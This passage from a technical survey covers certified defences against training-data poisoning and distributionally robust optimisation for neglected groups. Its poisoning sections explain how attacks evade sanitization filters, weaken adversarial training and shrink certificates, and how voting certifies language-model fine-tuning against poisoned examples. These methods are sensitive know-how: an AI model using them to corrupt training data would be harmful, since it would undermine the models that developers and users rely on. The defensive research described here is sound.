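In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade five filters. Two were the sphere and the slab. The other three removed examples that had a high training loss, were far from their nearest neighbours, or did not fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter discarded 5% of each class. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam detection and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever filter the defender used.

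The defences wrongly assumed that a harmful example looks unusual on its own. An example surrounded by copies of itself has close neighbours. The copies together also influence the model more than a single example would, so their training loss can be low. Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison does not weaken it. For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, if the region that passes the filter is fixed and convex, two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that the same amount of spread-out poison could. Clusters are less effective at evading the sphere and slab defences, so the attacks include those defences' limits as constraints.

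The fastest attack first chooses a model with a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. It then searches for poisoned examples that cancel the gradient of the clean loss at that model, so that training does not move away from it. This attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, compared with 286 minutes for an attack that follows the gradient of the test loss. Stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single example, sometimes made the defender more vulnerable because the model could no longer fit the poisoned examples without changing its other predictions.

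The results of these attacks were consistent with the certificates. The gradient attack had no appreciable effect on ones and sevens, where the bound had shown that small amounts of poison are harmless.

### Small changes to every training image

Filtering does not help if the attacker slightly alters every image and leaves the labels correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training limits the damage if no image has moved by more than the training radius ε. The argument has three steps:

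1. If the altered image is within ε of the clean one, the clean image is within ε of the altered one and has the same label.
2. The clean image therefore belongs to the threat set around the altered image, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss there.
3. Averaging over all examples shows that the clean risk is at most the worst-case risk on the altered data.

Suppose the attacker moves the input (1, 0) of the earlier two-unit network to (1.2, 0). The loss at the altered input is 0.341, below the clean loss of 0.474. The worst-case loss within 0.2 of the altered input is 0.474, so the bound equals the clean loss. A defender who used a radius of 0.1 would calculate 0.403, which is too low.

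Adversarial training only estimates this worst case, so Tao and colleagues suggest certified training for a stronger guarantee. They tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy.

| What the attacker does | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.62 | 85.18 |
| Adds changes generated by a trained network | 15.76 | 82.84 |
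| Pushes each image towards a wrong class | 15.70 | 84.18 |
| Makes each image easier to classify | 61.35 | 86.74 |
| Adds one pattern per class that suggests a wrong class | 9.40 | 86.37 |
| Adds one pattern per class that suggests the right class | 13.58 | 83.18 |
| Adds one random pattern per class | 10.12 | 84.57 |

The random patterns work because they identify the class perfectly during training and are absent from the test images. Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 9.4 points when the data was unaltered. Adding random noise to the training images instead of using adversarial training gave only 10.52% to 63.36% accuracy on the altered data.

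The defender has to guess the attacker's radius. When the attacker used a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the best training radius was about 0.4 for the non-random class patterns and 0.25 for two attacks that change each image separately. A radius of about 0.1 removed most of the effect of random patterns. The theorem gives a sufficient radius, but a smaller one can preserve more accuracy.

How well a defence works also depends on which changes the threat set allows. Tao and colleagues trained networks on images that combine a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network relied on the digit alone, and its accuracy fell from 99.9% with informative digits to 49.1% with random ones. Adversarial training against arbitrary changes to the digit, with the photograph held fixed, raised accuracy with random digits to 91.2%. It lowered accuracy with informative digits by 8.6 points, to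 91.3%.

### Altered data that weaken adversarial training

The 2021 theorem limits the clean risk but not the error under a later attack. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) exploited this gap by making training images slightly easier to classify. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each training image by up to 8/255. Adversarial accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at the same radius.

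| Training images | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Altered | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Altered | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |

The altered data reduced adversarial accuracy by 11.6 points but raised clean accuracy by 5.9, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved. The same pattern appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where adversarial accuracy fell by 5.6 to 15.1 points.

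A variant of Tsipras and colleagues' task, with one reliable feature and many weak ones, shows the mechanism. Each weak feature has an average of η in the direction of the label, which the attacker increases to η + ε in the training data. Adversarial training at radius ε can remove only ε of this, so the classifier learns to rely on the weak features. In clean test data their average is only η, and an attack with ε = 2η can reverse their direction. Training at radius ε + η would have stopped the classifier from relying on them.

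A training radius of 2ε is enough for any data distribution, because the altered training image and any image a later attacker can produce are both within ε of the clean image, and so at most 2ε apart. In the experiments, a radius of 14/255 worked best, slightly less than twice the attacker's radius. It gave clean accuracy 8.1 points lower than training on the same data at 8/255, but only 2.2 points lower than training on clean data at 8/255. The 2.2-point difference is uncertain because accuracy at 14/255 had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

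The poisoning attack needs control over much of the dataset. When 80% of the images were clean, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% with entirely clean data. When 40% were clean, it was 46.98%, and with no clean images it was 37.61%.

### Smaller certificates after poisoning

A certificate computed for the finished network remains valid even if the training data was poisoned, but poisoning can make the certified radius smaller. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues demonstrated this in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) for randomised smoothing, which certifies predictions by a vote over noisy copies of the input. They altered training images of one class but kept the labels correct, and on CIFAR-10 they changed each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8/255.

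The attack repeatedly trains a model on the current poisoned data with a robust training method, then adjusts the poison to reduce the model's average certified radius on the target class. The table gives results for ships, with noise of standard deviation 0.25. Misclassified images have a radius of zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data |
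|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.76 | 26.84 |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.84 | 72.41 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.76 | 55.78 |

SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier, while MACER trains directly for a large certified radius. Poison designed for one method also harmed models trained with the others. The poison harmed MACER models less, but this is weak evidence that MACER is safer, because Mehra and colleagues optimised the poison against a version of MACER that used two noisy copies of each image, then trained the victim model with 16.

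Older poisoned data, designed to harm ordinary training, reduced accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36% for an ordinary network, but only from 88.84% to 88.38% for one trained with Gaussian noise. Testing a robust training method against existing poison can therefore make it look much safer than it is against an attacker who designs poison for that method.

### Bounds on the trained weights

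A more direct defence calculates every set of weights that training could produce from the permitted versions of the data. If all of them give the same correct prediction for an input, no permitted poisoning can change that prediction.

Earlier methods apply interval arithmetic to each training step, but the intervals can become too wide to be useful. Suppose a weight w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the gradient is w − 1, and each step subtracts half the gradient. The new weight is 0.5w + 0.5, which lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as unrelated and gives 0.85 to 1.15, so the calculated range widens even though the true range halves.

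*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this within each step. It writes the predictions, loss, gradients and weight update as constraints in one optimisation problem, with the training data and current weights as unknowns. The problem contains on-or-off choices for the ReLUs and products of unknowns, because weights multiply inputs. A solver finds the smallest and largest possible values of each new weight. The method carries only these limits into the next step. This loses some precision but keeps the bounds sound.

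Their example uses the same hidden units as the two-unit network, outputs h₂ − h₁, and takes inputs between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between −4 and 2. The solver finds the true upper limit, which is 0 because x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ when neither input is negative.

Besides small changes to numbers, the constraints can cover categories, allow changes in only one direction or exempt a particular class. Lorenz and colleagues found that their bounds were more stable than those of earlier methods and gave higher certified accuracy when the permitted changes were large.

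The guarantee applies to a fixed training procedure with known starting weights. Its main drawback is the computation required, since each training step involves solving two optimisation problems per weight. A network with 1,000 weights needs 2,000 solutions per step, and the ten-million-weight CNN7 from the image benchmarks would need more than 20 million. A developer may therefore lose accuracy by having to choose a very small network. Lorenz and colleagues consider the approach especially suitable for tabular data.

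### Certificates for generated text

Splitting the data among many models requires no calculations inside the network, so it works for language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide the fine-tuning data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). Changing one training example affects only one model's vote, which reduces the leading token's lead by at most two. If that lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k examples cannot alter the result.

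They certify stability, which means that the output stays the same, and validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 19 models give 10 votes to one token, 7 to another and 2 to a harmful one. Changing two votes can replace the leading token, so stability holds against only one changed example. Making the harmful token win takes five changed votes, so validity holds against four changed examples.

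For longer text, the models have to vote on each token before generating the next, because a changed token affects everything after it. The certificate for the whole text is the weakest of its tokens' certificates. Voting on complete phrases is faster, but the models may spread their votes over slightly different wordings, which weakens the guarantee.

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a language model with about a billion weights to choose among 150 software tools. Each copy learned from 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The main comparison had no model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so how much splitting the data reduces accuracy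 is unknown.

Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel could remove the delay but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantees were much weaker for data that teach a model which responses people prefer. With 20 models, simple voting guaranteed that an average of about six tokens would stay unchanged if one training example was altered, and at most half a token if nine were. The guarantee of validity lasted longer, averaging 20 to 25 tokens with one altered example and 8 to 9 with nine.

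Voting also reduced the success of a practical attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. Where a single model was most vulnerable, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.73%. This reduction is not certified, because a vote among 20 models can guarantee a result against at most nine altered examples. The certificates also cover only poison in the fine-tuning data, not in the data used to train the original model.

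## Bounding the loss on unlabelled groups

Ordinary training can neglect a small unlabelled group because the group contributes little to the average loss. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound whose only assumption about the groups is that each makes up at least a share α of the data.

Their method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest average loss over many reweightings of the data. This highest average is the upper bound in the common objective, and DRO usually minimises it without a separate clean-loss term. Equal weights are among the permitted reweightings, so the clean loss cannot exceed this bound.

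### From a minimum group size to a bound

A reweighting multiplies the weight of each example by a factor r, and the average factor is 1. Measuring the loss of a single group is one such reweighting. For a group that makes up 10% of the data and does not overlap with the others, r is 10 for members and 0 for all other examples. In general, r cannot exceed 1/α for a group with share α.

Hashimoto and colleagues measure the size of a reweighting by its chi-square divergence, the average of (r − 1)². Since r lies between 0 and 1/α, r − 1 lies between −1 and 1/α − 1. If α is at most 1/2, the square of r − 1 is therefore at most (1/α − 1)², and so is its average. Every group thus corresponds to a reweighting within this radius, which gives

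loss of the worst group ≤ highest reweighted loss within radius (1/α − 1)².

For α = 0.1, the radius is 81, which is larger than necessary. The 10% group's divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, because only a tenth of the examples have the factor 10. A radius of 1/α − 1 is always enough, since the average of r² cannot exceed 1/α.

A simpler bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the examples is the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the highest losses, taken over a fraction α of the examples. Suppose that of ten examples, eight have a loss of 0.2 and the other two have losses of 0.4 and 2.0. A group of at least 20% contains at least two examples, so its average loss is at most the average of the two highest losses, (0.4 + 2.0)/2 = 1.2.

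| Quantity for α = 0.2 | Value |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.40 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 1.20 |
| Chi-square bound, radius 1/α − 1 = 4 | 1.47 |
| Chi-square bound, radius (1/α − 1)² = 16 | 2.00 |

At radius 16, the reweighting can put all the weight on a single example. Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved in *DORO* (2021) that the average loss on the worst share of examples never exceeds the chi-square bound with Hashimoto and colleagues' radius.

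All these bounds can be far above the true worst-group loss, because the examples with the highest losses may belong to different groups. The bounds are tightest when the members of each group have similar losses.

To train with the chi-square bound, a developer can use an equivalent formula, the minimum over all thresholds η of

η + C × √(average of max(0, loss − η)²),

where C = √(1 + (1/α − 1)²). Examples with losses below η have no influence. Any η gives a valid upper bound, so developers can tune it like other training settings.

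### What the bound gains and costs

Hashimoto and colleagues first simulated a service that loses users in proportion to its error rate and retrains on those who remain. A single classifier could be accurate for both of the service's two user groups, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only 50% of the time on the other. With ordinary training, random differences in group size grew, and in most runs the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

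Hashimoto and colleagues also trained text-completion systems on tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. Paid testers retyped tweets with the systems' help and rated the systems, giving 1,000 responses. The researchers used these responses to simulate how the user groups would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while both fell slightly for the majority. The testers were assigned a dialect and weren't selected for speaking it.

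Later measurements on other datasets were less favourable. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy from Zhai and colleagues. The tasks are to predict whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS), whether a celebrity has blond hair (CelebA), and whether an online comment is toxic (CivilComments).

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Average of the worst share | Chi-square bound |
|---|---|---|---|
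| COMPAS | 69.31 / 68.83 | 68.52 / 68.22 | 67.93 / 67.32 |
| CelebA | 95.01 / 53.94 | 82.83 / 66.44 | 83.85 / 67.76 |
| CivilComments | 92.04 / 64.62 | 89.11 / 63.90 | 90.08 / 65.55 |

On CelebA, training on the worst share lowered average accuracy by 12.2 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points. On COMPAS, both bounds lowered average and worst-group accuracy, and on CivilComments neither clearly helped the worst group.

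Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extended DRO to models that predict the time until an event such as death. Their models often scored better on fairness measures than models trained with other fairness methods, but were less accurate than models trained without a fairness term.

### Why the bound can select the ordinary classifier

When each error counts as 0 or 1, the bound on the error rate depends only on the average error, because the worst reweighting puts as much weight as it can on misclassified examples, whichever groups they come from. Suppose model A is wrong on 6% of every group, while model B is wrong on half of a group that makes up 10% of the data and makes no other errors. A's average error is 6% and B's is 5%. In the worst tenth of examples, A is wrong on 60% and B on 50%, so minimising the bound selects B, even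 though its worst-group error is 50% and A's is 6%.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the model with the lower bound on its error rate always has the lower ordinary error, as long as the bound is below 1. Their proof covers the chi-square bound and a family of similar ones.

Training uses smooth losses, which do distinguish between errors, but this may not help. Hu and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. They also showed that for any two-class model, every point where DRO training can settle is one where ordinary training with a steeper loss can also settle. A steeper loss can change a limited model's predictions, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers.

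Their remedy is to let the user divide the training data into groups and to give every example in a group the same factor. They tested it with linear models, using the classes as groups. The table gives the ordinary error rate, then the error rate after the worst permitted change in class proportions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, any reweighting | DRO, whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
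| Letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

Unrestricted DRO gave little or no protection. Reweighting whole classes helped greatly on Adult and Letter, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 and 5.0 points. On Satimage it lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.0 points and did not help. Reweighting also requires the developer to know the groups.

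### A bound that vanishes during training

The developer calculates the bound on training examples, and a large network can fit all of them. If every training loss falls to 0.001, no reweighting of the examples can give an average loss above 0.001, however badly the network does on new members of a group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2019) showed this failure even when group labels were available. Its method, Group DRO, minimises the highest average loss among the labelled groups. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Another, MultiNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on test data.

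| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, standard settings | Group DRO, strong weight penalty | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 93.5 / 86.7 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | – | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, every model had at least 99% accuracy on its worst training group. Group DRO still helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

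Two forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, fixed the method. These were penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual and stopping training early. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.1 points. The strong penalty did not help the language model used for MultiNLI.

Regularisation works only when combined with the group objective. Ordinary training with the strong penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. A network that cannot fit every example will get some wrong, and minimising the average loss concentrates those errors in the small groups.

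Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explained why reweighting alone has so little effect. Suppose a linear model has three weights, all starting at zero, and is trained on two examples, (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1, 0) with target −1. Each update can change only the first two weights, so the only exact fit the model can reach is (1, −1, 0). Giving one example more importance changes how quickly training reaches this fit, but training still ends there.

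They proved the same for any linear model with more weights than examples, if the inputs are linearly independent and the squared training loss goes to zero. Very wide networks approximately follow the same rule if the importance of each example settles at a positive value. A weight penalty makes little difference unless it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss stays below a small value δ, predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to √δ, plus an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

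This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, which needed strong regularisation. The proofs assume long training and extremely wide networks, so they do not rule out gains from early stopping.

### Outliers that capture the reweighting

Mislabelled examples often have high losses because the model predicts the true class. If the example with loss 2.0 in the group of ten is mislabelled, it contributes 2.0 of the 2.4 total used to calculate the bound for α = 0.2, and training focuses on fitting a wrong label.

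To test this explanation, Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-loss examples from the 5,049 in the COMPAS training set. DRO became more accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated sharply, while ordinary training changed only slightly. The label-flipping experiment is stronger evidence than the removal experiment, because removing high-loss examples can also remove difficult but correct ones.

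Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses at each training step and calculates the bound from the rest. In the ten-example case with ε = 0.1, it discards the example with a loss of 2.0, and the bound falls from 1.2 to 0.31. This is an improvement if that example was mislabelled, but it hides a real problem if the example came from a neglected group.

The guarantee also becomes weaker. If outliers make up a share ε of the training data, Zhai and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss on clean data is at most the larger of

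3 × DORO bound and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is about 3σ, so even a DORO bound of zero would allow a substantial loss.

DORO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.44% to 72.17% on CelebA and from 63.90% to 68.00% on CivilComments when applied to training on the worst share. With the chi-square version on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.76% to 68.33%, a gain well within the uncertainty, and average accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

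The settings that worked best did not match the theory. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, but DORO performed best with α = 0.25, where the bound covers only groups that make up at least 25% of the data. At α = 0.2, the best ε was 0.005, which discards the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses and so could include more than half of the smallest group. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels on validation data to choose the final model. They tried choosing the model with the lowest bound, but found no satisfactory method that didn't use group labels.

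*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother method, which still gives outliers too much weight even though it does not minimise the worst case directly. *Contextures* (2025) also recommends DORO, but it relies on the same COMPAS tests and so adds little independent evidence.

### Restricting the groups

Members of a real group often share a simple feature, such as a land background, whereas randomly mislabelled examples do not. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) uses this difference by having a second, deliberately simple network set each example's weight from the main network's features and the class label. This second network can increase the weight of all waterbirds on land, but cannot easily pick out scattered labelling errors.

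The table compares this method with DRO on the worst share, Group DRO and JTT. Group DRO uses the group labels. JTT trains a model, increases the weight of examples with high losses and trains again. Each pair of numbers gives average and worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst share | JTT | Simple groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.1 / 71.0 | 96.3 / 75.5 | 93.2 / 86.6 | 94.1 / 86.3 | 93.2 / 91.1 |
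| CelebA | 95.4 / 46.9 | 82.2 / 64.7 | 87.6 / 81.3 | 86.7 / 80.9 | 92.3 / 88.4 |
| CivilComments | 92.3 / 57.2 | 92.3 / 60.2 | 90.8 / 69.4 | 90.5 / 68.7 | 88.5 / 70.0 |

On CelebA, average accuracy fell by 13.2 points with the worst-share method, 8.7 with simple groups and 3.1 with Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was lowest with the worst-share method and highest with Group DRO. Much of the drop in average accuracy on this dataset therefore comes from not knowing the groups. JTT did about as well as the simple-group method on the original data, but worse after the researchers added random label errors to Waterbirds and CelebA.

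Because of the restriction, the guarantee no longer covers groups that the simple network cannot identify. The method also did not clearly help when the test data came from new sources. On tumour images from hospitals absent from the training data, its two versions reached 70.4% and 71.2% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for ordinary training and 66.8% for DRO on the worst share.

A few group labels can tighten the bound without this loss of coverage. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) consider every way of assigning the unlabelled examples to groups that is consistent with the known labels and approximately matches the groups' overall proportions. The worst of these assignments gives an upper bound on the true worst-group loss if the correct assignment is among them, which is very likely when the estimated proportions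 are accurate. Suppose the ten examples form groups of two and eight, and a label shows that the example with a loss of 2.0 belongs to the larger group. The smaller group's average loss is then at most 0.3 and the larger group's at most 0.45, so the bound falls from 1.2 to 0.45.

When the data come from several known sources, such as hospitals, a developer can restrict the worst case to mixtures of those sources. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) mix only the relationships between inputs and labels, and take the inputs from unlabelled data at the new site. In a numerical example with two sources, their method had a lower worst-case loss than ordinary training and Group DRO, whether the first source supplied 10% or 90% of the data. This comparison favours their method because it uses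 the same worst-case loss that the method minimises. The guarantee holds only if the new site's relationship between inputs and labels is a mixture of the known ones.
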